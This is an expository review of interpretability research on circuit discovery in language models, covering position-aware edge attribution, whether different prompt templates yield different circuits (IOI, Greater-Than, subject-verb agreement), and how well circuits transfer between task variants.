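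This first version depends only on the text, so it could join tokens that the studied model treats differently. The second version adds a saliency mask, which marks the tokens that affect the model most. For each token, the researchers multiply its vector by the gradient of the metric with respect to that vector and take the length of the result. They pass these lengths through a softmax and mark every token whose share exceeds 1/n in a prompt of n tokens. In "Then, Michael and Matthew had a long argument, and afterwards Michael said to", the mask covers "Matthew", "afterwards" and both mentions of "Michael". The researchers instructed Claude to give a token its own span if the mask marked its role in many prompts.

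The span boundaries can determine which token positions a circuit can treat separately. One schema from this procedure had separate spans for the first and second person in the sentence. Another, which the paper uses to show how a schema is applied, puts "Jason and Crystal" in a single span for the main characters. A circuit built on the second schema can't include an edge at the recipient's name without also including it at the giver's.

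The share of valid prompts varied between runs. In three runs on IOI for GPT-2 small, it was 48.1%, 92.4% and 88.8% without the mask, and 88.5%, 98.7% and 65.2% with it. The main results use the run with the most valid prompts for each method and exclude invalid prompts. In those runs, a human annotator and Claude divided the prompts the same way on 81.5% to 100% of spans. Two other models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, did not produce enough valid applications.

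### Results for GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B

Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts per task to find the circuits and another 500 to test them. They studied IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, Greater-Than only in GPT-2 small, and Winobias only in Llama-3-8B. For IOI and Greater-Than, they kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. Llama-3-8B had 0% accuracy on Greater-Than because it splits a year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, while the prompt ends after two digits.

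They report two kinds of faithfulness. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's metric divided by the full model's:

soft faithfulness = m(circuit) / m(full model)

This formula doesn't subtract the ablated baseline. Hanna and colleagues' averages for Greater-Than would give the fully ablated model a score of −0.46 / 0.81, or about −0.57, whereas the standard formula gives 0. Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit predicts the same next token as the full model. On an IOI prompt where the full model's logit difference is 3.8, a circuit with a difference of 0.5 gets a soft score of only 0.13, but it passes the hard test if "Mary" is still its top prediction. Haklay and colleagues prefer the hard measure because it concerns what the model outputs.

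One edge between two spans can stand for a different number of token-level edges in each prompt, so the researchers measure circuit size by translating the circuit back to each prompt's real graph, counting the edges there, and averaging over prompts. By this measure, a single edge of a position-aggregated circuit counts as 12 edges in a Greater-Than prompt.

Position-aware circuits reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes in all four combinations of model and task. On Greater-Than, PEAP matched the faithfulness of position-aggregated EAP with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Claude's schemas worked well, and the mask generally made them about as good as the hand-written ones. On IOI in Llama-3-8B, Claude's schemas did slightly better than the hand-written ones. Haklay and colleagues suggest that a schema designed around GPT-2 small's circuit may not suit the larger model, but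 they found no significant difference between the schemas there across repeated trials.

On Winobias, soft faithfulness first dropped sharply as the circuits grew from very small sizes. The metric compares the correct profession with the biased one, and the full model preferred the biased one on all these prompts. The drop therefore means that the small circuits leaned towards the correct answer, and they often gave it outright. Larger circuits returned to the biased answer. This drop and recovery was especially strong in circuits that treated token positions separately. One possible reason is that the search adds components that favour the correct answer before those that favour the stereotype, but the paper did not analyse the components.

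### How much of the saving comes from counting?

The circuits are smaller partly because of how edges are counted. In Greater-Than, the clean and corrupted prompts first differ at the eighth token, where "41" becomes "01", so ablating an edge at the first seven tokens changes nothing. A position-aggregated circuit still includes that edge at all seven positions, so 7 of the 12 copies of each within-token edge add to the circuit's size but can't affect its faithfulness. Dropping those copies makes the circuit less than half as large, regardless of how the model processes the prompt.

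Even if each aggregated edge mattered at only one of the 12 tokens, keeping just that copy would shrink the circuit by a factor of 12 at most. A bigger reduction has to come from choosing different edges or from the edges between tokens. Each head has 234 edges between tokens in a Greater-Than prompt, so a method that keeps them all whenever it keeps the head would produce a much larger circuit. A useful comparison would take the edges of an aggregated circuit, drop the copies with low scores at their own positions, and test what is left. If this trimmed circuit did as well as PEAP's, the advantage would come mainly from removing copies that matter little. If it did worse, the aggregated search must have chosen the wrong edges, as the argument about cancellation and overestimation predicts.

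The starting year in Greater-Than shows that span boundaries alone can affect how faithful a circuit is. The hand-written schema and the one Claude made with the mask split the year into two spans, the first two digits and the last two. Without the mask, Claude put all four digits in one span, and the circuits were less faithful at small sizes but caught up as they grew. This is expected from how edges are counted. The "17" has the same activations in both prompts, so joining it to the "41" adds nothing to the scores of edges within a token, but each such edge now takes up two places. The circuits may therefore have lagged more because of wasted places than because the important edges weren't found.

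### One order of spans per circuit

A schema also requires the same spans in the same order in every prompt. An edge from IO to S1 exists only when the recipient's name comes first, because later tokens don't affect earlier ones. The IOI dataset contains both orders, so Haklay and colleagues split it into two datasets, each with its own schema, and extracted a separate circuit from each. Their main results use the sentences that name the recipient first. They split Winobias the same way, by whether the right answer was the first or the second profession.

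A schema could cover both IOI orders by putting the two names in one span, but that would mix the signals that the method is supposed to separate. The position-aggregated approach can use all the prompts together. Position-aware circuits are therefore more detailed but describe a narrower set of prompts. The two orders would need separate circuits even if the same heads did the same work in both, so the need for separate circuits doesn't show that the mechanisms differ.

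### Positions in later studies

Later work has used position-specific circuits to find where two computations differ. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied three models that accept both text and images. In one of their five tasks, the model counts objects that appear either in a picture or in a list of words. Their circuits consist of attention heads and individual MLP neurons at particular positions. The researchers divided each prompt into the data (the picture or list), the query and the last token, and compared the circuits for the two formats.

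The text and image circuits had almost no overlap at the data positions, 12% on average at the query and 38% at the last token, on a scale where 0% is the overlap of random circuits and 100% is a perfect match. The query figure is notably low, given that the query's words are the same in both formats. Reporting only the average over the three parts, about 17%, would have hidden this pattern. For the data positions, the study compared only the heads and neurons and ignored position, because no word in a list matches a particular patch of an image. It also still required every position to have a fixed role, and left out prompts that did not fit.

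Circuit sizes are also hard to compare between images and text when each token position is scored separately. The image circuits contained 15% of the components on average, and the text circuits contained 7%. Nikankin and colleagues expected this difference because an image takes up more tokens and each token needs its own components.

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) studies more coarsely how Gemma-2-2B learns a task from examples in its prompt. Its circuits describe which positions send information to which others through attention, without selecting individual heads. As with a schema's spans, one position may contain several tokens, such as a whole example answer. Each circuit keeps all connections within any position it includes, so the graph is small enough to test by patching.

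Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) have since applied PEAP to larger models in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They studied five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters that grade texts on a scale from 1 to 5. The clean prompt deserved the higher rating in half of their pairs, and the corrupted prompt did in the other half. This created another cancellation problem, because an edge that carries the rating might score 0.4 on the first kind of pair and −0.4 on the second, which average to zero. Scoring positions separately does not prevent this, because the scores cancel between pairs of prompts. They therefore multiplied each score by 1 or −1, depending on which prompt deserved the higher rating, so that the signs agreed.

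Their version of PEAP also simplifies the edges between tokens. The score multiplies the change in the value vector by the head's existing attention weight:

edge score ≈ ± attention weight × (clean value − corrupted value) · gradient

If the corruption changes only a head's attention pattern, this term is zero. In the worked example above, the term would capture the effect of the corrupted value but not the effects of the corrupted key and query.

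In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges to their clean values in a corrupted run recovered nearly all the difference in ratings. On one task in Gemma-3-27B, five edges were enough. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to that model concentrating its computation in a few late edges. But this is a denoising test, so the five edges may be only the last part of a much larger circuit, like the neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example.

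Computing power was a limit even so. For one grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, the search had to evaluate about 1.46 million candidate edges, and the researchers used no more than 500 prompt pairs for any task. When they compared circuits, they ignored positions and counted only which components each edge connected. On two tasks in Gemma-3-12B, circuits from two halves of the data had Jaccard indices of 0.22 and 0.26, compared with 0.07 at most for random edges. These are low values, and they would presumably be lower still if the positions had to match. (Both circuits also recovered almost none of the rating difference, so they may be unusually poor examples.)

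### When positions add little, or hide something

Scoring token positions separately does not always change the conclusions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recalculated EAP-IG scores separately for five token positions, in five models and under five input conditions, then compared the scores from different conditions using cosine similarity. The conditions looked about equally similar either way, with similarities from 0.949 to 0.982 when positions were kept apart and from 0.948 to 0.987 after summing over them. Because scores with opposite signs can cancel in the sum, we can't tell from these figures how much of the remaining difference lies in the edges and how much in the positions. The study didn't search for new circuits with positions kept apart, so it leaves open whether the selected edges would have changed.

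A search over single positions can also miss effects that are spread over many tokens. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patched components on 160 prompt pairs, first with a focus on the last token and then at all 34 tokens together. The attention block in layer 18 did not stand out in any single cell of the first analysis but was a major contributor in the second. The paper attributes this to small effects at several positions, each below the threshold, that add up. A group of components in the middle of the network also appeared only when all tokens were patched, though they may simply act at tokens other than the last.

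Layer 18 resembles edge E in the table of toy scores, with moderate effects at several tokens and no large one. Haklay and colleagues consider such an edge overestimated when it ranks high, but if its small effects belong to one distributed computation, ranking by position underestimates it. Scoring each edge both by position and in total would show which ranks depend on the method. An edge with a high total but no high single score probably acts across the prompt. If an edge has a high single score but a total near zero, its effects at different positions cancel out, and the aggregated circuit would omit them.

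## Do different templates for the same task yield different circuits?

A schema can line up two differently worded prompts, but it doesn't show whether the model processes them with the same components. Studies of this question seem to contradict each other, partly because they averaged over different sets of prompts before comparing the circuits.

### Single prompts, single templates and mixed datasets

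Researchers can extract a circuit from each prompt and compare prompts, or average the edge scores within each template and compare templates. They can also average the scores over a dataset that mixes many wordings, then reword the dataset and compare the circuits from before and after paraphrasing.

Circuits for single prompts are the noisiest because they aren't averaged over prompts with different names or nouns. The baseline for comparing them across templates is the overlap between the circuits for two prompts from the same template.

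Mixed datasets have the opposite problem. Their circuits can be very stable even when every template has its own circuit. Suppose a model has four edges and the circuit keeps the two with the highest scores:

| Prompts | Edge A | Edge B | Edge C | Edge D | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 only | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 | A, B |
| Template 2 only | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | C, D |
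| 60% template 1, 40% template 2 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.16 | A, C |
| 40% template 1, 60% template 2 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.24 | A, C |

The circuits for the two templates have a Jaccard index of 0, while the circuits for the two mixtures have an index of 1. High overlap between circuits found on mixed datasets is therefore not evidence that the templates share a circuit.

### One circuit for each prompt

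Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts per task, covering all of the task's templates, and used CEAP to extract a circuit for each prompt. To compare the prompts, they ranked all of the model's edges by absolute score for each one and mapped the rankings with UMAP, which places similar items close together. They also calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits, generally at a circuit size where the average unfaithfulness was below 0.2.

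For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Measured by the Jaccard index, circuits from the same group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. A UMAP projection of the edge rankings showed the same two clusters, but it is weaker evidence because UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between clusters and the rankings include thousands of edges that hardly matter. The overlap within each group also provides a baseline for comparing single prompts.

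Two prompts from this task have mostly different circuits, though the circuits overlap far more than they would by chance. One prompt contrasts "The senators like to watch television shows and" with a version about a single senator. The other contrasts "The teachers the parents" with "The teachers the parent", where the next verb has to agree with the second noun. The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share 164 of them (a Jaccard index of 0.126), while two random sets of these sizes would share about 16.

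These two prompts also differ in where the noun that determines the verb appears. In six of the 15 sentence frames Wu and colleagues used, this noun is the last word of the prompt, so its number is already available at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the other nine, more words follow the noun, and attention heads have to carry its number forward to that position. A circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" therefore needs edges that carry the number forward, which a circuit for "The teachers the parents" may not need.

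The noun's position determines where the input is corrupted. If only the last word changes, all the edge scores come from the final position, but if an early noun changes, they can come from many positions. So if the two groups follow this division, their lack of overlap reflects both a real difference in what the model has to do and a difference in what the contrast can detect.

The groups are unlikely to be the singular and plural versions of the frames. Each frame comes in both versions, and they differ only in which of the two prompts counts as clean. Swapping the prompts reverses both the path CEAP follows and the sign of the metric. These reversals cancel, so a pair of prompts gets the same scores in both versions.

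### IOI, Greater-Than and a second model

Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis for IOI and Greater-Than, and for all three tasks in Pythia-160M. They conclude that in every case the models use different circuits for different templates. The evidence is less clear for some of these tasks than for subject-verb agreement.

The IOI prompts came from 14 templates: seven wordings, each with the two names in either order. In GPT-2 small, the circuits did not reach the unfaithfulness target even with 6,000 edges, the largest size tested. The comparison therefore uses circuits of that size, which contain over 18% of the model's edges. Two random selections of 6,000 edges would have a Jaccard index of about 0.10, so only an index well above that would indicate that these circuits have much in common.

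All the Greater-Than prompts use the same sentence, and the paper's "templates" are groups of prompts whose starting years have the same tens digit, as in 1341 and 1347. Templates 1 to 9 form a continuum instead of separate clusters, which seems natural for a quantity that changes gradually. Because the sentence stays the same, the result doesn't show whether rewording changes the circuit. A model could use slightly different edges for 1320 and 1380 and still process every phrasing of the question in the same way.

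### Do sparse models merge the circuits?

If people can solve a task with a single procedure, a model could in principle solve it with a single circuit. Wu and colleagues interpret separate circuits for separate templates as a sign that the model has learned redundant algorithms. They tested whether there is less of this redundancy in the models from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which are trained with most of their weights forced to zero. These models have smaller task circuits, possibly because the circuits for different templates have merged.

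The sparse models work with Python code, so the researchers built two new tasks. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the other, it must predict a colon and a new line after "else", but not after "elif". Every circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges, and two random circuits of that size would have a Jaccard index of about 0.03. The table gives the average index between circuits for prompts from different templates.

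| Model | Quotation marks | Else or elif |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (dense) model | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 7.4 million | 0.307 | 0.382 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 1.9 million | 0.320 | 0.411 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million, with sparse activations too | 0.257 | 0.329 |

The sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights is the closest match to the dense model in prediction quality. Its templates overlap no more than the dense model's do, and on quotation marks they overlap less. Making the activations sparse as well lowered the overlap further. (Activation sparsity makes the output jump at some points, and CEAP can't attribute those jumps to edges, but the circuits still had low unfaithfulness.)

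Among the sparse models, the overlap between templates does rise as the number of nonzero weights falls, but so does the overlap between circuits for the two different tasks, by about as much as the overlap between templates does on the quotation-mark task. Wu and colleagues suggest that the remaining components may each serve more purposes, so circuits would share edges without sharing an algorithm. A simpler explanation is that a model with fewer weights has fewer usable edges, so any two circuits of a fixed size are more likely to include the same ones. Under either explanation, the overlap between templates could rise even if the model still used a different algorithm for each.

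### Tracing attention without a corrupted prompt

All of these circuits depend on corrupted prompts, and a new template usually changes the corrupted prompt too. So we can't tell from these circuits alone whether the model's computation differs between templates or only the contrast between the original and corrupted prompts does. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* with ACC++, an improved version of their earlier method, attention-causal communication. ACC++ finds a circuit for each prompt from a single forward pass, without a corrupted prompt or patching.

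ACC++ asks why an attention head attends where it does. Take a head at token t that attends strongly to an earlier token s. The match score between the two tokens is

match score = xₜ · Ω xₛ

where xₜ and xₛ are the residual streams at the two tokens and Ω is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The method then works as follows:

1. **Split the head into channels.** Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up a matrix, turns the match score into a sum over separate channels, Σₖ σₖ (xₜ · uₖ)(vₖ · xₛ). In each channel k, the head looks for direction uₖ at token t and direction vₖ at token s, and σₖ is the channel's strength. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels.
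2. **Split the residual stream into its sources.** For each earlier component, the part of its output at token t that lies along one channel's direction is a candidate signal.
3. **Score the signals.** Each signal adds some amount to the match score of every token that the head could attend to. Integrated gradients estimate how much of the attention weight on token s is due to each signal.
4. **Remove the strongest signals.** ACC++ deletes signals in order of their scores and recalculates the attention weight after each deletion. It stops when the weight falls below a threshold, and the deleted signals become edges of the circuit.
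5. **Repeat further back.** The same procedure finds signals at the source tokens, and then explains the attention of the earlier heads that sent the signals. The whole trace starts from the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer.

In the IOI experiments the threshold is 2.5/t, which is 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head attended equally to all t available tokens.

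Suppose a head at the fifth token attends to "Mary", and three signals reach it. The threshold is 2.5/5 = 0.5.

| Signal | Added to the match score of "Mary" | Added to each of the other four tokens | Share of the attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.00 |

Together, the signals give "Mary" a match score of 5 and the other tokens 2 each, so "Mary" gets 0.83 of the attention. An even spread would give it 0.20, and the last column divides the difference of 0.63 among the signals. Signal 3 raises the match score of "Mary" as much as signal 1 does, but its share is zero because it raises the scores of all the other tokens by the same amount. Without signal 1, the attention on "Mary" falls to 0.40, which is below the threshold. The circuit therefore includes signal 1 and omits the other two.

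An edge in such a circuit has a narrower meaning than one found by patching, because it represents only a signal that influenced where a head attended. The circuit doesn't trace the information that the head copied from that position, or what caused an MLP block to send a signal. On IOI, ACC++ circuits averaged about 150 edges in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and 215 in Gemma-2-2B.

### Which IOI prompts share a circuit

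Franco and colleagues built 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They traced the circuit for each prompt that the model completed correctly. They counted two circuits as similar if they shared many edges and those edges used the same channels. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the most similar groups of circuits.

In GPT-2 small, the prompts split cleanly by name order into two clusters, one with sentences that introduce the recipient first ("Mary and John … John gave") and one with sentences that introduce the giver first ("John and Mary … John gave"). Neither cluster had clear subgroups by wording. In Pythia-160M, the circuits instead formed many small clusters that matched the wordings, with little sign of a consistent division by name order. In Gemma-2-2B, the two orders tended to separate somewhat, but the boundary was blurred and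 several clusters mixed both orders and wordings.

These patterns appeared without a corrupted prompt, so at least some template effects come from how the model processes the clean prompt. This supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion, but it isn't a replication, because the two methods define edges differently.

The threshold could still have contributed to the clusters in Pythia-160M. It depends on a token's position in the prompt, so a longer opening clause lowers the threshold at the final word, and lower thresholds generally produce larger circuits. Two wordings could therefore get somewhat different circuits just because their lengths differ. This doesn't apply to the split in GPT-2 small, because swapping the two names doesn't change the length of the sentence.

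The clusters also became easier to separate as Franco and colleagues described the circuits in more detail, first listing only the components, then the edges, and then including the channels. Much of the difference between templates may therefore lie in what the components send each other, and comparing heads alone would understate it.

### The signals that differ

Franco and colleagues compared the most typical circuit from each of the two clusters in GPT-2 small to find out what separates the clusters. Many of the signals that reached the heads were nearly the same in both circuits, but similar signals sometimes went to different heads. For example, a head in layer 3 of one circuit received almost the same signals as a head in layer 4 of the other.

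The circuits differed most clearly at head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers that copy the answer. Both circuits include this head, but the signals reaching it at the final "to" pointed in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity was negative). A language model wrote short descriptions of the signals, based on the texts in which each signal was strongest.

- **Giver first:** In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair. Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to". The name mover then attends to "Kelly". The same signal is strong in computer code where "Y" follows "X" or "col2" follows "col1".
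- **Recipient first:** In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, so a marker for second items can't identify it. The model relies on more general signals, such as one for tokens in structures that repeat or mirror an earlier element.

In both circuits, the same five MLP blocks also mark the answer as a proper noun.

This fits the earlier measurements of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, which found that position had more than twice the effect of the name's identity. If these heads mainly convey which of the two positions to avoid, reversing the names should change their signal greatly. The signals at the final "to" point in opposite directions, which could mean that one signal is simply reversed, a smaller difference than two separate mechanisms. But then the signals on the names' side would also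 point in opposite directions, and their similarity was close to zero. The two sentences differ in wording as well as name order, although wording seems to matter little in GPT-2 small.

The descriptions are less certain than the clusters. Franco and colleagues used a second language model to test whether each description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random text. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a meaningful description, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B.

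Clustering can clearly separate two groups of prompts even when their circuits share most of their edges. In Pythia-160M, for example, the circuits are very similar for prompts in which two people "were working at" a place and prompts in which they "were commuting to" it. Both circuits use head 5 in layer 4 to mark the repeated name. The commuting sentence also contains the word "to" twice, and the same head marks the second "to" as well, apparently so that the model can identify which one introduces the recipient. The change in wording adds to the circuit without replacing it.

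### The same task in four languages

Franco and colleagues also translated the IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese, which made 800 prompts including the English ones. The multilingual model mGPT used mostly the same heads and MLP blocks in all four languages. Its circuits clustered first by name order and then by language, so the circuit for a French prompt was closer to the circuit for an English prompt with the same name order than to one for a French prompt with the other order. Gemma-2-2B's circuits clustered by language only.

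Languages with similar grammar had more similar circuits. Across pairs of languages, circuit distance correlated with syntactic distance at 0.83 in mGPT and 0.80 in Gemma-2-2B. These correlations are tentative because four languages make only six pairs, but they suggest that a change of wording can alter the signals while leaving the list of components almost unchanged.

### Why paraphrased datasets gave similar circuits

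Méloux and colleagues found much less sensitivity to wording. They repeatedly paraphrased the prompts in a dataset, used EAP-IG to extract one circuit from each paraphrased dataset, and compared the circuits. The mean Jaccard index was 0.799, compared with 0.561 for bootstrap resampling.

The two averages cover different tasks because the paraphrasing experiment left out subject-verb agreement. The table compares only the model-task pairs included in all three tests.

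| Task | Model | Paraphrased | Fresh data | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| **Average** | | **0.80** | **0.75** | **0.43** |

The gap between paraphrasing and bootstrapping is even larger on matching tasks, but fresh data is the better baseline because the low bootstrap figures have problems. On average, paraphrasing a dataset changed the circuit no more than drawing new prompts did. Compared with fresh data, paraphrasing made almost no difference on IOI, while on Greater-Than it lowered the overlap in one model and raised it in the other.

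Wu and colleagues nevertheless cite the October 2025 preprint of this work for the observation that paraphrased prompts can yield dramatically different circuits, but the preprint doesn't support such a strong statement. It gives the same mean of 0.799 as the 2026 conference version and describes the circuits from paraphrased prompts as more stable than those from bootstrapping. However, its abstract lists paraphrasing among several changes and reports high structural variance overall, which may explain the citation.

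The measurements conflict much less than this suggests. Wu and colleagues found near-zero overlap on subject-verb agreement, the task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. Méloux and colleagues' prompts for that task all had the form "The" plus a noun, so they lacked the variation in sentence structure that may separate the two groups.

IOI in GPT-2 small is the only combination of task and model that both studies tested with different wordings. Its index of 0.89 after paraphrasing is roughly what the ACC++ results would predict, because GPT-2 small's circuits depended on name order and hardly at all on wording. Paraphrases that keep the balance between the two name orders should therefore leave the average circuit almost unchanged. The circuits also differed greatly in size. Méloux and colleagues typically kept a few dozen edges or fewer, while Wu and colleagues used 6,000 in their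 comparison. A few dominant edges could be the same for every template even if thousands of weaker ones vary.

A more direct test would be to average the scores within each template and compare the resulting circuits between templates, at several circuit sizes. The baseline would be the difference between circuits from two fresh samples of the same template. Wu and colleagues already extracted circuits of this kind when they measured how much CEAP's results vary between samples, so most of the data should exist. For subject-verb agreement, the averaged circuits from the two groups would almost certainly differ, because the circuits for single prompts are similar within each group and barely overlap between groups. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the ACC++ clusters suggest that circuits would differ a lot between the two name orders but only a little between wordings.

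## Does a circuit found on one template work on another?

Two templates' circuits may differ only in edges that hardly matter, or they may share nearly everything except one edge that a template needs. The Jaccard index counts both kinds of edge equally. A transfer test instead measures how well the edges work on another template. Researchers extract a circuit from one template's prompts, ablate everything else, and measure how faithful the circuit is on the other template's prompts. A circuit for template A may work on B while B's circuit fails on A, which the Jaccard index can't show because it gives a single number for the pair.

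### When a transfer counts as a failure

A low score on new prompts isn't enough to show that transfer has failed, because perhaps no circuit of that size does well on them. Rai and colleagues therefore compare the transferred circuit with the target's own circuit, on the same test prompts:

shortfall (A → B) = faithfulness of B's circuit on B − faithfulness of A's circuit on B

If template A's circuit scores 0.70 on template B and B's own circuit scores 0.72, the shortfall is only 0.02. If B's own circuit scores 0.95, the shortfall is 0.25.

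To decide whether a shortfall is larger than chance would produce, they estimate a noise floor. They resample a variant's 200 test prompts twice, score the same circuit on both resamples, and record the difference. They repeat this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. A transfer fails if its shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The floors ranged from 0.013 on arithmetic to 0.219 on entity binding, with a median of 0.056.

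The floor covers only chance variation in the test prompts, although a new sample of discovery prompts would also change the circuit. The rule also doesn't penalise overshoot. In one case, a transferred circuit scored 1.98 where the target's own circuit scored 1.11. The transfer counts as a success even though the transferred circuit is further from the full model's behaviour.

### The original IOI circuit on changed prompts

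People often summarize the hand-built IOI circuit as a three-step algorithm: find the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the circuit on prompts where this algorithm should fail because both names occur at least twice. One version inserts "Mary was happy" into the usual sentence, just before "John gave a drink to". Another adds a third "Mary".

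They used 200 prompts of each kind. The table gives the logit difference between the right and wrong names and, in brackets, its ratio to the full model's logit difference. This ratio doesn't subtract an ablated baseline.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit rebuilt for these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 (0.90) | |
| Recipient named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 (1.29) | 1.62 (0.77) |
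| Recipient named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 (2.59) | 0.97 (0.79) |

The full model did worse on the new prompts, but the original circuit still did well on them. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the test handles token positions. The original circuit lets information about repeated names enter only at the second "John", and the test ablates the same paths from the second "Mary". The circuit therefore receives a clear signal to avoid "John" and hardly any signal that "Mary" also occurs twice. One of the heads that steer attention away from repeated names attends about equally to both repeats in the full model, but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary".

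Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the label for the second mention of the giver. It is a side effect of the ablation, not how the model solves the task. To run the test, someone has to label the S2 token in the new prompt, and that label already identifies the wrong answer. The label doesn't help a position-aggregated circuit, because such a circuit keeps the same edges at the second "John" and the second "Mary".

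A new search with path patching found the same 26 heads for the changed prompts. The rebuilt circuits needed 10 more edges for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third, which raised the total from 110 to 120 and then 130. The original circuit therefore has a Jaccard index of 0.92 with the circuit for prompts that name the recipient twice. Adding the ten missing edges lowers the ratio of the circuit's performance to the model's from 1.29 to 0.77. Although 0.77 is not much closer to 1, the rebuilt circuit includes the competing signal from "Mary".

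An average score can also hide prompts on which a circuit gives the wrong answer. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such prompts by comparing three published circuits with their full models on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts per task. It measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's, which is 0 when they match perfectly. In matched pairs, the corrupted prompt kept the details that the original studies had held fixed, such as the place and object in IOI. In mixed pairs, any clean prompt could be paired with any corrupted one.

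| Circuit | Matched: average | Matched: worst | Mixed: average | Mixed: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

Even with matched pairs, the IOI circuit failed badly on some ordinary sentences. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the prompt ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model's top prediction was "Stephen", but the circuit's was "Jacob". Seven of the ten worst matched-pair examples listed in the paper involve a kiss or a necklace, two of only eight possible objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, but they did not identify any. The Greater-Than circuit was more reliable, and its top prediction was a valid year in all ten of its worst cases.

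A circuit can fail on some prompts from its own task even when the template stays the same. A transfer score averaged over 200 prompts could hide these failures.

### Transfer between 32 variants of four tasks

In the largest of these tests, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Each variant changes the syntax, the complexity or the domain (the kind of words that fill the slots).

| Task | Variants | What changes |
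|---|---|---|
| IOI | 7 | Name order, passive voice, a third person, an extra sentence, or letters instead of names |
| Entity binding | 17 | Number of items in the list, position of the item in question, punctuation, or box labels |
| Arithmetic | 5 | Two or three numbers, symbols or words, and three phrasings of the question |
| Sequence completion | 3 | How much of a repeated pattern the model has to match |

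An entity binding prompt might put a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then end with "Box D contains the". A sequence completion prompt repeats a list of names and then breaks off, and the model has to supply the next name.

For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges, or about 1,600 in GPT-2 small. They tested the circuits on 200 other prompts per variant. The models were GPT-2 small and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each used only on tasks it could do reasonably well. They compared only variants that differ along a single axis, so that they could attribute a failure to that change. This gave 137 pairs, one of which they dropped because its noise floor was about 1.22.

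| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

Of the 136 pairs, 101 come from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that task. Among the other 35 pairs, both circuits transferred in 15, only one did in 16, and neither did in 4.

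The table also doesn't distinguish small failures from large ones. The two one-way results on arithmetic come from shortfalls of only about 0.03. On IOI, 22 of the 42 transfers failed (counting each direction separately), but only seven fell short by more than 0.2.

### Name order in GPT-2 small

In GPT-2 small, circuits clearly transfer in only one direction between the two IOI name orders. Rai and colleagues extracted one circuit from recipient-first sentences and another from giver-first sentences. They repeated the search with exact patching instead of EAP-IG.

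| Circuit from | EAP-IG, recipient first | EAP-IG, giver first | Exact patching, recipient first | Exact patching, giver first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient-first prompts | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Giver-first prompts | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

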